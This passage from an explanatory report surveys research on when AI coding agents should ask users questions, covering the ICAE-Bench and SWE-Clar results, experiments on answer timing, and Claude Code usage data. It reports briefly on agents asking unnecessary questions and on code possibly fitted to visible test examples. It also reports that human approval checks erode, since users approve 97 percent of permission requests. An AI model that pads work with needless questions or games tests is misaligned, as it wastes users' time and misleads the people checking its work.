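The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed only 38.2 percent of the test cases, and no model wrote more than 13 programs that passed all their test cases. Stronger models' programs usually ran but returned wrong outputs, while weaker models' programs more often failed to build or run, or lacked the script needed to test them.

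The benchmark's developers varied the number of questions allowed on 50 of the smaller projects, using the model GLM-5.1:

| Questions allowed | Missing requirements recovered (%) | Test cases passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.9 | 22.9 |
| 16 | 63.8 | 37.4 |
| 24 | 71.4 | 34.4 |

Raising the number of questions from 8 to 16 helped a great deal. Raising it to 24 recovered more requirements but did not improve the code, and a larger share of the questions matched nothing in the simulated user's records. The final three-point drop is too small to mean much on 50 projects with one model, but there is no sign that the extra eight questions were worth the user's time.

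The form of the answers mattered more. The simulated user could supply example inputs with their expected outputs if the agent asked for them. When the developers instead placed the same examples in the agent's workspace as runnable files, the share of test cases passed rose from 37.4 to 61.8 percent, although the agent recovered slightly fewer requirements. Some of that gain could have come from the agent fitting its code to the examples, which count toward the score, but *ICAE-Bench* reports that performance also improved on a separate set of difficult cases the agent never saw. These improvements did not require more answers from the user.

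*SWE-Clar* let agents ask any number of questions. Its 100 tasks come from Upwork jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The job records yielded 512 critical requirements, or about five per job. The simulated client answered only focused questions and told agents that asked for the whole specification to choose a topic first. The saved conversations contain 4,418 questions. If these all come from the main experiment, in which nine models each attempted every job, agents asked about five questions per attempt.

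That is a small burden for a $4,000 project, but the agents stopped asking too soon. On average, they ended the conversation with complete information on only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the first request, depending on the model. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test on 67 jobs, and the weakest did so on 39.

The researchers also tested two of the models without any questions and with complete requirements from the start. The table shows the percentage of jobs on which the software passed every test.

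| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The questions recovered 62 percent of the possible gain for Luna and just over half for Flash. Better questions could presumably recover more. But more than a quarter of the jobs failed even with complete requirements, so answering more questions would not have fixed every job.

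Agents sometimes understood a requirement but still failed to implement it correctly. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, each agent explained what the software should do. In 6 to 8 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was right but the code failed the tests for that requirement. In one case, Luna correctly explained that the program should reject malformed data but accept an empty history. However, its code first converted the data to a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list.

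GPT-6 Astra met 88.5 percent of individual requirements. If failures were independent, it would complete about 54 percent of jobs with five requirements but only 9 percent of jobs with 20. It actually completed 67 percent of jobs, which implies that failures cluster in the harder ones, but a project with more requirements is still more likely to have at least one go wrong.

None of these experiments measured how the number of answers a task needs changes as the task gets longer. How much ICAE-Bench leaves out was a design choice, and SWE-Clar counts only requirements that could be recovered from past conversations. The studies do show that a few questions can help a great deal, even on whole projects.

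### When to ask

The best time for a question depends on how much of the work relies on the answer. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

In this formula, C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If half of them did, the user's answer is worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, so it underestimates the answer's value in most programming, where the agent can rewrite its code.

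To measure the effect, the researchers took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied it at a fixed point in each run, between 10 and 90 percent of the way through. The agents couldn't ask for it. The tasks included 18 versions of coding problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts at these 18 succeeded, in percent.

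| Missing information | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 | 83 |
| Constraint | 81 | 74 | 68 | 56 | 81 |
| Input | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 | 83 |
| Context | 92 | 67 | 92 | 75 | 67 |

The coding results contradict the abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Agents that received information about the goal, a constraint or an input late still did clearly better than agents that never received it. Earlier information was generally better, and the number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the information came later. The results for context are mostly noise, since agents did worse with complete instructions than with the context missing. The other results are also rough because they come from so few problems.

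On a benchmark of short tasks with various online tools, timing mattered much more. Information about the goal raised the success rate from 40 to 78 percent when it came 10 percent of the way through the task, but did not help from 70 percent of the way onward. Asking about the goal early is therefore a sensible default, though on coding tasks a late question is usually better than none.

Agents don't time their questions this way on their own. In 300 runs on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 percent of its runs, with the first coming 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent of its runs, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet had a higher success rate than GPT-5.2, 11 percent compared with 3 percent, although it asked less often and later. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to be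 strong evidence about the effect of asking questions.

*SWE-Clar* reports that Luna and Flash completed far fewer jobs when they could also ask questions during the work than when they had to finish their questions before coding. Luna's completion rate fell from 49 to 26 percent, and Flash's fell from 39 to 13 percent. Both models also explained the requirements less accurately at the end. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers as they revised the code. Agents may also put less effort into asking early when they can always ask later.

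This result seems to conflict with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a person gains by updating the objective during the work. But the simulated client never changed its mind after seeing a first version, so the experiment left out the main reason for asking late. It does show that later answers help only if the agent is good at revising its plans. Asking questions early, and again only when something new comes up, would fit both findings, but neither study tested this.

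### Questions and approvals in practice

Anthropic's analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, gives some idea of how often agents and users interrupt each other. The median turn, meaning the stretch of work between a user message and the next time the agent stops, lasts about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

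Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Some of the common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops (%) |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 |
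| To request missing credentials or access | 12 |
| To get approval before acting | 11 |

Only about one stop in eight was explicitly about an unclear request, although asking the user to choose between approaches can also reveal what they want. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The data also doesn't show whether the answers improved the code.

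As users gain experience, they review fewer actions but interrupt more often. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among fairly new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Experienced users seem to watch for problems and step in when they see one, which works only for problems that are visible while the agent runs.

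Frequent requests for approval can also become routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those actions may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled study described in the announcement, and quoted in Willison's (2026) commentary of the same title, provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers received a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused.

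Anthropic used this study to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome, and paid testers may take less care than people working on their own projects. Approving a command is also different from judging whether a test is correct. Still, someone who has accepted hundreds of correct tests in a row could easily accept a wrong one, and the agent would then treat it as confirmed. An automatic check can take over some decisions about whether a command is safe, but it can't determine whether the user wants repeated numbers dropped.

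People may pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), a software vendor's account of the announcement, reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone. But if the figure is right, users read plans and object to them, so a plan is a good place for an agent to ask its most important questions.
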